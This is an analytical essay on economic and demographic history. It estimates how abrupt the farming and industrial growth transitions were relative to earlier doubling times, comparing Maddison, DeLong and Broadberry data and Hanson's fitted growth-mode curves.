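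Evidence from cemeteries conflicts with the findings of Zahid and colleagues. When women have more children, a larger share of the dead are young, so the ages of skeletons give a clue to fertility. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's comparison of 200 cemeteries, which points to a fairly abrupt rise in fertility with farming. He estimated that the average number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found evidence in both European cemeteries and the radiocarbon record that population growth rose after farming arrived, and the two kinds of evidence were significantly correlated.

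Zahid and colleagues reply that skeletons can't show the death rate, which is needed to calculate growth from fertility, and that deaths must have risen almost in step with births. They calculate that, with the survival rates of modern foragers, 4.11 births per woman give growth of 0.04 per cent a year, and 4.15 births double it. If births had risen by even one per woman with no change in mortality, populations would have grown extremely fast. Fertility and mortality must have stayed in close balance over the long run, but populations could still have grown a great deal in the short run.

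### How a slow average can hide fast growth

Anthropologists who have lived among foragers find that their populations grow quickly. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) gives recorded rates from 0.26 per cent a year for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa to 2 per cent for the Ache of South America. Archaeological estimates for past foragers are mostly near 0.04 per cent. Gurven and Davison calculate that 100 people growing at 1 per cent a year would reach today's world population in under two thousand years. Foragers existed for far longer than that and remained few, which is known as the "forager population paradox".

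Repeated collapses would explain it. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year for a century becomes 2.7 times as large. If a famine then kills 61.5 per cent of the people, the survivors outnumber the original population by 4 per cent, and average growth over the century is 0.04 per cent a year. If the famine kills 63 per cent, average growth is about 0.0008 per cent. A difference of 1.5 percentage points in the famine's death rate therefore raises the doubling time from 1,700 years to 89,000.

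Tax records show swings of this kind among the Sámi of northern Finland and Norway, who then lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year in good times. In part of northern Finland, the population fell sharply between 1577 and 1590, after warfare between Sweden and Russia. It fell sharply again between 1645 and 1655, after rapid growth, when communities complained of hunger and a lack of game.

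Radiocarbon dates would not show such swings. Tallavaara and Jørgensen took a simulated population that rose and fell in cycles of 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 imaginary samples from it, added realistic dating errors, and processed the samples as an archaeologist would. The resulting curve tracked the population's average size and sudden, lasting changes in the environment's food supply, but it did not show the cycles.

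They conclude that archaeological growth rates show how the number of people an area could support changed over time. In their view, forager populations can't keep growing for thousands of years unless the environment becomes richer. If the 0.04 per cent reflects recovery after the ice age, foragers in a stable climate might have grown hardly at all, and their doubling time would be very long. Gurven and Davison, who studied ten small-scale societies, doubt that collapses are the whole explanation. To cancel out the growth of the fastest-growing groups, severe disasters would have to strike less than ten years apart, which is worse than anything in the ethnographic record. They find it more plausible that disasters combined with somewhat lower fertility or higher mortality than anthropologists observe today.

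Early farmers had booms and collapses too. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes how population in most regions of Europe rose after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds growth around the central Mediterranean from 8,100 years ago, a peak about 7,500 years ago and then a thousand-year decline. The speed-up from foraging to farming could therefore take almost any value, depending on which centuries are compared. The doubling times in the ratio, for both foraging and farming, have to be averages over several thousand years, collapses included.

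### Farming's own doubling time

Hanson's two fitted models give doubling times of 860 and 909 years for farming, hence the round figure of 900. The population figures in DeLong's table give an average of about 1,000 years from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, but the doubling time was 570 years in the last millennium BCE and 1,600 years in the next. The average rises to 1,700 years if the count begins in 10,000 BCE, when some people were farming or about to start but world growth had not yet picked up.

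Garfinkel objects that the data can't support estimates like these. He points out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 would change the apparent trend, and that real errors could easily be larger. DeLong's table lists 170 million people in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies a doubling about every 1,100 years. Raising the year 1 figure by a factor of 1.5, to 255 million, lengthens the doubling time to about 2,000 years, and lowering it by the same factor, to 113 million, shortens it to about 800.

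Christiano took Garfinkel's key point to be that scholars made up much of the historical data, often with a model of population growth in mind, so nobody can use the data to learn how growth behaved. DeLong's income estimates are a clear example because he derived them from population growth.

In his reply, Christiano largely accepted this for the period between the year 1 and 1500. He thought the figure for the year 1 could well be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would rule out inferring growth rates from it. But he thought the data were still useful over longer spans. Output grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, he reasoned, and at that pace it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The actual increase is uncertain but was much smaller, so growth must have sped up at some point. He granted that the argument is weaker if output only doubled between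 the year 0 and 1500, because the same pace would then imply a hundredfold rise in the earlier period, which is far more plausible. DeLong's population figures rise 42-fold over that earlier period.

The two also disagree somewhat about the radiocarbon studies. Garfinkel thought there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the studies are almost entirely uninformative about the pattern of growth. Christiano said he didn't trust them to track changes in growth while people were changing how they lived and what kinds of objects they made. He also thought growth before farming was probably slow but above zero, which would keep the time ratio for farming above zero too.

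After this exchange, estimates of the ratio for farming span two orders of magnitude, and estimates of the farming era's doubling time run from about 800 to 2,000 years. The second range matters more for the industrial transition, because that transition's time ratio is its length divided by the farming era's doubling time. A 200-year transition would have a time ratio of 0.25 if the doubling time were 800 years and 0.1 if it were 2,000.

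## Measuring the industrial transition

Historians have much better evidence for the industrial transition than for the farming one, but its time ratio can still come out below 0.1 or above 2. Part of that range comes from uncertain figures, and much of the rest comes from whether the calculation covers the whole world or only Britain, where the change began.

### World output since 1500

*What We Owe the Future* found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, DeLong's and Maddison's. The Maddison Project, an international group of scholars, continues Maddison's work. Its latest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries up to 2022.

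Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, last updated in July 2026, joins three datasets into one world series. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, growth rates from the Maddison Project's database between 1820 and 1990, and growth rates from Maddison's own final database, from 2010, before 1820. So for the centuries in which the transition began, the newest world series grows at the same rates as Maddison's 2010 series. Scholars have since made new estimates for single countries, and Our World in Data lists series for India from 1600 and China from the year 1000 among the Maddison Project's sources, but these don't affect the world total before 1820.

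The table gives Maddison's own totals up to 2008 in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for inflation and for price differences between countries. They include 1913, which is missing from Our World in Data's series. Each growth rate is the average since the date in the row above, unless the row gives another date.

| Year | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
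|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 248 | 0.145% (since 1000) | 480 years |
| 1700 | 371 | 0.20% | 345 years |
| 1820 | 695 | 0.52% | 133 years |
| 1870 | 1,111 | 0.94% | 74 years |
| 1913 | 2,733 | 2.09% | 33 years |
| 1950 | 5,332 | 1.81% | 38 years |
| 2008 | 50,974 | 3.89% | 18 years |
| 2025 | about 180,000 in 2021 dollars | 3.36% (since 2000) | 21 years |

The last row uses World Bank figures, which measure output in different dollars. Its growth rate can be compared with those in the rows above, but its output can't.

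Using different prices makes little difference to the early growth rates. HumanProgress gives world output in 2011 dollars as $430 billion in 1500 and $1.2 trillion in 1820, the same 2.8-fold rise as in the table. The choice of prices can still matter for later periods, because world growth is an average of national growth rates weighted by the size of each economy, and the reference prices determine those sizes. Bolt and van Zanden compare the biases that different reference years introduce in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

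The totals for 1820 and earlier are rough. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, Maddison described his first attempt to carry world output back to 1500 as a "rough aggregate estimate", made mainly to emphasise how much growth accelerated after 1820. His later figures for China show one reason the totals are rough. He put Chinese income at $600 a person in 1600, 1700 and 1820, so his estimate of Chinese output rises from $83 billion in 1700 to $229 billion in 1820 only because the population rises from 138 million to 381 million. That increase makes up 45 per cent of the growth in world output over the period. Excluding China, world output grew by 0.40 per cent a year instead of 0.52.

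The figures improve after 1820, but no official statistics fully cover the components of output before 1900, according to a note by the Maddison Project's scholars that Our World in Data reproduces.

Scholars also disagree about when world growth sped up. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that pockets of growth existed before 1820 but the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. The table shows growth in total output more than doubling between 1500–1700 and 1700–1820. Both can be true because the Centre's new data are for output per person, and population growth accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in total output between 1700 and 1820. Someone who measures total output will tend to date the start of the transition earlier than someone who measures output per person.

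### Dating the world transition

The industrial transition could plausibly be dated from 1760 to 1840 (the conventional dates of the British Industrial Revolution), from 1700 to 1900, or from 1700 to 1950. The Centre's reading suggests a fourth option, from 1820 to 1950.

Maddison's table has no figures for 1760, 1840 or 1900, so counting doublings requires interpolation. If output grew at a constant rate between 1700 and 1820, it was 371 × e^(0.0052 × 60) = 508 billion dollars in 1760. The same method gives 838 billion in 1840. By these estimates, output doubled log₂ (838 ÷ 508) = 0.7 times in those 80 years.

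| Dating | Length | Time ratio, 900-year doubling time | Time ratio, 800 to 2,000 years | Doubling count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | 80 years | 0.09 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.7 |
| 1820–1950 | 130 years | 0.14 | 0.07–0.16 | 2.9 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 years | 0.22 | 0.10–0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1700–1950 | 250 years | 0.28 | 0.13–0.31 | 3.8 |

In Maddison's figures, output rose from $371 billion in 1700 to $2,733 billion in 1913. That is a 7.4-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings, which is sometimes rounded to three. Interpolating his figures gives 4.0 doublings between 1765 and 1960, the same as DeLong's series, though the two series are not independent after 1820.

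Of the four datings, 1700 to 1950 fits best. The shortest gives the most striking ratio, but it doesn't describe the world as a whole, because in 1840 world output was still growing by less than 1 per cent a year, under a third of today's rate. Measuring from 10 to 90 per cent of the rise in growth gives a much later end date. If growth rose from 0.08 to 3.36 per cent a year, those marks are about 0.4 and 3 per cent. World growth passed the lower mark around 1700 or a little later. It averaged 1.8 per cent between 1913 and 1950 and 4.8 per cent between 1950 and 1973, so it passed the upper mark around 1950.

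Between those marks the growth rate rose about 7.5-fold, or 2.9 doublings, while output doubled 3.8 times. The growth response is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.55 for Roodman's long-run curve. The gap is not large, and a start date 50 years earlier or later would change it.

The time ratio stays below 1 for any reasonable estimate of the doubling time before the transition. Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1500 imply a doubling time of about 1,200 years, which gives a ratio of 0.21 for the 250-year transition. His figures for 1500 to 1700 imply a doubling time of 345 years, which raises the ratio to 0.72. That doubling time is probably too short to use, because growth may already have been speeding up by then.

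### The same calculation for Britain

*British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues, gives annual output estimates back to 1270, built up from output in agriculture, industry and services. The estimates cover England before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. The Maddison Project uses the same estimates for the United Kingdom, so its figures are not an independent check.

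The calculation should use the continuous index instead of the levels in pounds, because the levels switch from England to Great Britain in 1700. Great Britain's output was about 15 per cent larger than England's that year, so the switch alone adds a fifth of a doubling to measured growth.

Crafts and Mills extended the series to 1913 and fitted straight-line trends to the logarithm of output, letting the slope change at a few dates. They found these growth rates for total output.

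| Period | Trend growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1348 | zero | none |
| 1348–1352, the Black Death | a lasting fall of 27% | none |
| 1353–1476 | −0.15% | none |
| 1477–1781 | 0.60% | 115 years |
| 1782–1913 | 2.04% | 34 years |

Christiano cited this estimate in an online argument with a defender of separate growth modes. He called 0.6 per cent a year "incredibly fast growth" for a farming society, since other farming societies took more than 1,000 years to double. He asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476. His opponent said it began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the close of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815.

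If the transition started in 1630, it lasted 185 years, or 1.6 doublings at the British economy's old doubling time of 115 years. The conventional dates of 1760 to 1840 give 80 years, or 0.7 doublings. Both figures are far higher than the world's.

In Crafts and Mills's model with straight trends, growth jumps from 0.60 to 2.04 per cent a year between one year and the next, so the transition has no length. They also fitted a curved trend for the years after 1781, which matched the data better. Their equation implies that growth jumped to about 1.3 per cent a year in 1782, rose to a peak of 2.27 per cent in 1857 and then declined. Measured from the jump to the peak, the transition lasted 75 years, with a time ratio of 0.65.

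Other researchers have found breaks at different dates in the same estimates. Crafts and Mills report that Greasley, Madsen and Wohar (2013) looked for exactly two breaks between 1270 and 2011 and placed them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills call that analysis superficial, and it wasn't the main purpose of the 2013 paper. If the two breaks marked the start and end of a transition, it would have lasted 271 years.

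| Dating of the British transition | Length | Time ratio | Doubling count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–1857, curved trend | 75 years | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 1760–1840 | 80 years | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 1630–1815 | 185 years | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1582–1853 | 271 years | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The time ratio varies nearly fourfold in this table and the doubling count only twofold.

Crafts and Mills give a narrow 95 per cent interval for growth between 1477 and 1781, 0.56 to 0.64 per cent a year, which puts the doubling time between 108 and 124 years. That interval depends on the trend being straight and the underlying estimates being right, and Crafts and Mills say they took the estimates as reliable. When they smoothed the series without assuming fixed trends, the standard error of trend growth was about 0.8 percentage points, so no difference in trend growth between any two periods was statistically significant, even with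 six centuries of annual data.

### How revisions to early growth change the British ratio

Economic historians have revised their estimates of British growth several times, generally making the Industrial Revolution look less sudden. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated a sharp acceleration. In 1992 Crafts and Knick Harley replaced it with a more gradual one, and Crafts and Mills find that the estimates by Broadberry and colleagues are close to Crafts and Harley's. An earlier paper on the same output series, *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1850*, also reports long-run growth rates broadly consistent with the 1992 estimates.

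These revisions change both parts of the time ratio, and both changes raise it. Historians know nineteenth-century output fairly well and work backwards from it. If growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than they had thought, the economy was larger in 1760. If the estimate of output in some earlier century is unchanged, growth between then and 1760 must have been faster. The old doubling time is then shorter, and the transition is harder to confine to a few decades.

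Medieval incomes are disputed, and Gregory Clark's estimates would lower the ratio instead. He estimated output from wages, rents and other incomes, and found that people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no better off than 400 years earlier, although he does see slow growth from about 1600. If income per person hardly grew, output grew little faster than population. England's population rose from about 3.12 million in the 1550s to 5.20 million in 1700, or 0.35 per cent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 200 years. With that doubling time, the ratio for 1760 to 1840 falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

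Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of productivity growth fell from 4 to 2 per cent a decade over successive versions of their paper. Adding population growth of 0.35 per cent a year gives a rough figure for output growth, with a doubling time of about 93 years in the earliest version and 126 years in the published one. This method overstates output growth, because extra workers on the same land each produce less, so the true doubling times are longer and the ratios lower.

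The Black Death affects the calculation even more. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England's annual output, in 1700 prices, fell from about £28.7 million in the early 1300s to £25.8 million in the 1550s, then rose to £65.9 million by 1700. The doubling time up to 1700 is therefore about 107 years measured from the 1550s, but about 330 years measured from the early 1300s.

| Basis for the old British doubling time | Doubling time | Ratio, 1760–1840 | Ratio, 1630–1815 |
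|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, earliest version, plus population | 93 years | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Output trend, 1477–1781 | 115 years | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Productivity, published version, plus population | 126 years | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Population alone, 1550s–1700 | 200 years | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Output, early 1300s–1700 | 330 years | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The farming era's doubling time should be an average that includes its collapses, as the average in the last row does. But that average starts just before the worst epidemic in English history, so it counts the collapse in full and may miss the growth that came before it. The output trend has the opposite problem because it starts near the bottom of the collapse. On Crafts and Mills's trends, output regained its 1348 level only around 1560, so recovery could account for about 80 of the 300 years of growth before 1781.

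The other 220 years are harder to explain as recovery, because output doubled nearly twice beyond its old peak. Either England's farming economy could grow by 0.6 per cent a year for two centuries, or the transition was under way by 1560. If it was under way by then, the British transition lasted about 300 years, up to the peak in 1857, and England's doubling time before it was much longer than 115 years. The estimates by Broadberry and colleagues can't give that doubling time, because output didn't grow between 1270 and 1560. If medieval England's output doubled every 900 years in the long run, like the rest of the farming world's, the ratio would be 0.33, close to the world's 0.28.

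The dispute over early British growth matters because assigning the years between 1560 and 1760 to a different growth mode can change the ratio from 0.3 to 1.6. Small revisions to the growth rate change it by only a few tenths.

### Why the world and British answers differ

The 80 years from 1760 to 1840 have a time ratio of 0.09 for the world and 0.7 for Britain. The difference comes entirely from the divisor, which is 900 years for the world and 115 for Britain. Britain was already growing unusually fast for a farming economy. Maddison's older figures for the United Kingdom show growth of 0.67 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, more than three times the world's rate and twice that of Western Europe.

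The lengths differ too, because countries changed at different times. The next table gives average annual growth in per cent, calculated from Maddison's totals.

| | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Western Europe | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Japan | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
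| India | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| China | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| World | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

British growth reached 2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870. Western Europe and Japan passed that rate between 1870 and 1913, and India and China only after 1950. So growth this fast took about a century to spread from Britain to the two most populous countries.

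Even a sudden change in British growth would at first have barely affected world growth. In 1820 the United Kingdom produced about 5 per cent of world output, so its growth of 2 per cent a year contributed about 0.1 percentage points to world growth. India and China produced nearly half of world output, and their combined output was lower in 1870 than in 1820. World growth rose between 1870 and 1913, although British growth did not, because other countries sped up and the fast-growing economies had come to make up a larger share of world output.

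The 250-year length of the world transition therefore includes both the time an economy takes to change and the time the change takes to spread between countries. Hanson's curve has the same problem because he fits it to world totals. If every country had changed at the same time and at Britain's pace, the world transition might have lasted 80 to 185 years, and its ratio would have been 0.09 to 0.21.

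Latecomers can change much faster than Britain did. Chinese output was only 7 per cent higher in 1950 than in 1820, which implies a doubling time of about 1,300 years. Output then tripled between 1950 and 1973. Even if China's transition took 30 years, its time ratio would be about 0.02. But China was adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, so this ratio is poor evidence of how fast a new growth mode can emerge.

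### Which answer to use

The world ratio of 0.2 to 0.3 is the one to compare with the farming transition, because the foragers' doubling time also comes from world population. It measures how long the world economy took to move from one growth rate to another, including the time the change took to spread. Using it to describe a future transition assumes that the next change will spread between countries about as slowly, relative to the old doubling time, as industry did.

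The British ratio describes the economy where the industrial transition began, so it suits questions about how quickly growth can rise in a leading economy before other countries catch up. It is also based on better data. But it covers only one country, with an unusual history, and it ranges from 0.2 to 2.4 under reasonable choices of dates and divisor.

The ratio of 0.09 combines Britain's dates with the world's doubling time, so it doesn't measure the transition of either economy. It supports only the claim that the Industrial Revolution was brief compared with the doubling time of the farming world.

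Researchers could use the data in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) to test whether Britain is typical of leading economies. The paper gives annual output per person for six European countries over 700 years, which researchers would first have to multiply by population to get total output.

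## Estimating the transitions by fitting a curve

Measuring the farming and industrial transitions directly requires choosing a start date and an end date for each. Another approach is to fit one curve to the whole history of output and calculate the length of each transition from the curve. Hanson did this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, he was the first to study output instead of population over so long a period. With this approach, the analyst doesn't have to choose dates but does have to choose the form of the curve. Hanson tried two forms that fit his data about equally well, and they give quite different transitions.

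### The data and the method

Hanson's modified version of DeLong's series has 54 data points between 2 million BCE and 2000 CE, only two of them before 10,000 BCE. He expressed output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

He fitted his curves by least squares on logarithms. This method finds the curve that minimizes the sum, over all dates, of the squared difference between the logarithm of estimated output and the logarithm of the curve's value. Because of the logarithms, a curve that is 10 per cent too high adds the same amount to the sum in 5000 BCE as in 2000 CE. Without them, the last few decades would determine almost the whole fit, because output was so much larger then.

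Hanson revised the paper several times in 2000, and the parameters below come from the May version. The abstract of the December version describes the same two models and the same contrast between a sharp farming transition and a smoother industrial one. It is more cautious about the future, saying only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. However, it shortens that mode's doubling time from weeks to days.

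### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler model adds up several economies that grow side by side without affecting each other. Each one has a size and a constant growth rate:

output = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t) + c₄e^(g₄t).

Hanson's best fit has these four terms.

| Term | Doubling time | Largest term from | Times the doubling time halved since the previous term | Doublings of output |
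|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The 7.2 in the first row comes from comparing hunters with an earlier trend. Fossils suggest that the largest brain size among animals doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years. Hanson included this trend as a reference mode while acknowledging that brain size isn't output.

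He found natural interpretations for every term except the one that doubles every 58 years. That term seems to be needed only because the industrial transition was slower than a sum of the farming and industry terms allows. Without it, the other three terms fit visibly much worse.

If the industrial transition is the period when this extra term dominates, it lasted from 1730 to 1903, or 173 years. Measured by time, that is 173 ÷ 860 = 0.20 doublings. Hanson's table gives 3.2 doublings of output for the same term, roughly a ninefold increase.

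But 1730 and 1903 are the dates when one term overtook another, and they don't match the marks at 10 and 90 per cent of the rise in growth. The fitted terms add up to growth of 0.64 per cent a year in 1730, 12 per cent of the way from the farming rate to the industrial one, and 2.7 per cent in 1903, only 58 per cent of the way. Growth passes the 10 per cent mark in about 1696 and the 90 per cent mark in about 1961. Between those marks, the transition lasted 265 years, output doubled 6.3 times, and the time ratio was 0.31.

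The length and ratio are close to the 250 years and 0.28 calculated directly from Maddison's figures. The doubling count is much higher than Maddison's 3.8, mainly because of the fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods since 1800. DeLong (1998) called this allowance somewhat arbitrary. It adds two doublings over two centuries, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year if spread evenly.

Roodman points out that the sum, taken literally, implies that all the later revolutions were already under way among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago, and differed only in how long they took to grow large enough to see. The industrial term can't be a real sector that far back, because before about the fifteenth century it was worth less than one person's subsistence. It was about half of world output in 1903, or around a billion subsistence incomes, and it halves every 15 years going backwards.

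### The CES curve

Hanson's second model replaces the extra term with a parameter for the suddenness of each transition. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The CES exponent a determines how the two modes combine. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, C is the larger of the two, and growth switches instantly when the new mode overtakes the old. As a approaches zero, the switch becomes slower. Hanson reads an exponent above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and an exponent below 1 as a sign that each makes the other more productive.

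To cover three modes, he combined hunting with farming and then combined the result with industry. This takes eight parameters (three sizes, three growth rates and two exponents), the same number as the sum of four exponentials.

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the old mode in | Times the doubling time halved | Doublings of output | CES exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | none |
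| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson found the difference between the two exponents plausible. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

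The 2020 date is harder to interpret. A March draft put it at 2019, and the programmer Hal Finney asked in a mailing-list reply (Finney 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*) whether agriculture could really still be producing more than industry. Hanson answers in the May version that the "old" mode must include much of the modern economy outside farming.

The two modes can't be sectors in the ordinary sense, because their outputs don't simply add. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times either of them. That is twice as much when a is 1, as in an ordinary sum, but about 1,600 times as much when a is 0.094. So in 2020 nearly all the output on the fitted curve comes from the interaction between the modes, and it makes little sense to ask which mode produced it.

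Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the new rate while it was still small. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the new mode is a scientific way of creating and spreading knowledge.

Finney's reply quotes the parameters of the March draft, written before Hanson replaced the two oldest population estimates. In that draft, the hunters' doubling time in the CES model was 130,000 years. By May it was 224,000 years, but farming's doubling time had changed only from 908 to 909 years, and industry's doubling time and both exponents had not changed. The two oldest estimates therefore affect the divisor for the farming transition and almost nothing else.

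### From the exponent to a time ratio

The exponent is hard to judge on its own, but it can be converted into the three measures of sharpness. Suppose the old mode grows at rate g₁ and the new one at g₂. Then the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two:

growth = w × g₁ + (1 − w) × g₂, where w = x^a ÷ (x^a + y^a).

The old mode's weight w falls over time because y^a grows faster than x^a. Let t₀ be the date when the two modes are equal. Then y^a ÷ x^a = e^(a(g₂ − g₁)(t − t₀)), which gives

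w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a(g₂ − g₁)(t − t₀))).

This is a logistic curve, which starts near 1, falls fastest at t₀ and levels off near 0. Growth has made 10 per cent of its rise when the new mode's weight is 0.1, and y^a ÷ x^a is then 1/9. At 90 per cent the quotient is 9. Between the two marks it grows 81-fold, and since the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.394,

length = 4.394 ÷ (a(g₂ − g₁)).

The old doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g₁, and the speed-up R is g₂ ÷ g₁. Dividing the length by the old doubling time gives

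time ratio = 6.34 ÷ (a(R − 1)).

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so average growth between the marks is halfway between the old and new rates. The doubling count is then the time ratio times (1 + R) ÷ 2, just as for growth that rises in a straight line. When the speed-up is large, the doubling count is close to 3.17 ÷ a, so it depends almost entirely on the exponent a.

When the speed-up is large, growth rises almost ninefold between the transition's 10 and 90 per cent marks, which is about 3.17 doublings of the growth rate. Dividing this by the transition's width of 3.17 ÷ a doublings gives a growth response of about a, the CES exponent. We can therefore compare the exponent directly with Roodman's 0.55 for the long-run trend.

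For farming, a is 2.4 and R is 224,000 ÷ 909 = 246. The time ratio is 6.34 ÷ (2.4 × 245) = 0.011. Multiplying by 224,000 years gives a transition of about 2,400 years, during which output doubles 1.3 times.

For industry, a is 0.094 and R is 909 ÷ 6.3 = 144. The time ratio is 6.34 ÷ (0.094 × 143) = 0.47, which makes the transition about 430 years long. Its midpoint is 2020, so it runs from about 1806 to 2234. Output doubles 34 times during the transition, about 9 times before 2020 and 25 times after.

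The next table compares these results with those from the sum of exponentials. For farming, the sum is the same as a CES curve with an exponent of 1.

| Transition and model | Length, 10 to 90 per cent | Time ratio | Doubling count | Growth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, sum | 5,500 years | 0.024 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Farming, CES | 2,400 years | 0.011 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Industry, sum | 265 years | 0.31 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
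| Industry, CES | 430 years | 0.47 | 34 | 0.09 |

All four time ratios are below 1, and in both models the farming transition was far more abrupt than the industrial one, relative to the old doubling time. But the models differ by a factor of two on how long the farming transition took. The data can't settle this, because only two of DeLong's dates, 5000 and 4000 BCE, fall within the 2,400-year transition in the CES curve, and the population figures for both are guesses.

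The March parameters also give a farming transition of 2,400 years, but the time ratio is 0.019 because the hunters' doubling time was shorter. When the speed-up is large, the transition's length in years depends almost entirely on the exponent and the new mode's doubling time. The old mode's doubling time matters only as the divisor in the time ratio.

### Growth since 2000

The CES results for industry depend on a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11 per cent a year. Even in its fastest period, 1950 to 1973, world output grew less than half as fast, and Japan's boom in those years also fell short of 11 per cent. Finney immediately doubted the 6.3-year figure and thought the 15 or 58 years in the other model more reasonable.

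Hanson's explanation was that the world was in the middle of a long, slow transition, so growth in 2000 was still well below its final rate. The years since 2000 test the curve, because he fitted it before they happened.

| | Output in 2025 relative to 2000 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| CES curve | 3.8 times | 5.3% |
| Sum of four exponentials | 3.1 times | 4.5% |
| World Bank figures | 2.3 times | 3.4% |
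| World Bank figures, plus 0.7 points for new goods | 2.8 times | 4.1% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since both curves were fitted to a series that includes DeLong's allowance for new goods. Even with that allowance, the CES curve overshoots by more than a third, while the sum of exponentials overshoots by about a tenth. The CES curve also overshoots between 2000 and 2019, rising 2.7-fold where Roodman reports a doubling.

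The direction of change is also wrong. On the CES curve, growth rises from 3.9 per cent a year in 1960 to 5.7 per cent in 2026 and keeps rising for two centuries, but actual growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been since 2000. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano noted that the modern slowdown is unexpected on both Hanson's curve and a hyperbolic one.

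A fit can produce such a high final rate because the early part of a transition reveals little about where growth will end up. While the new mode's weight is small, the data can mostly be used to estimate how quickly growth is speeding up. In Hanson's fit, the new mode's contribution to growth rises each year by about 1 per cent of its current value, which is roughly a times g₂. A slow move towards a very high growth rate looks nearly the same as a quicker move towards a moderate one until growth starts to level off.

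Growth since 2000 suggests that the new mode's doubling time is about 21 years, and Maddison's figures give a time ratio of 0.28. With these values, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.5, which is more than five times Hanson's value and close to Roodman's long-run growth response. The 34 doublings and the 430 years therefore describe a transition that the world economy doesn't seem to be going through, so they are weak evidence about the industrial transition.

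### Hanson's own tests

Hanson checked both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the next century with what happened. Output in his series rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise. The CES model forecast a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. It still gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and Hanson concluded that timing estimates are less reliable than growth-rate estimates.

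The sum does succeed, but the result makes it look somewhat better than it is. If DeLong's allowance for new goods is spread evenly, it accounts for about a factor of two in the 37-fold rise and adds the same growth each year before 1900 as after, so any model with an exponential term would extrapolate it correctly.

The agreement between 6.4 and 6.3 years shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is correct. World output was doubling about every 33 years around 1900 and about every 15 years in Hanson's series around 2000. Both fits give a final doubling time far shorter than any in the data they used, and growth since then has moved away from that pace.

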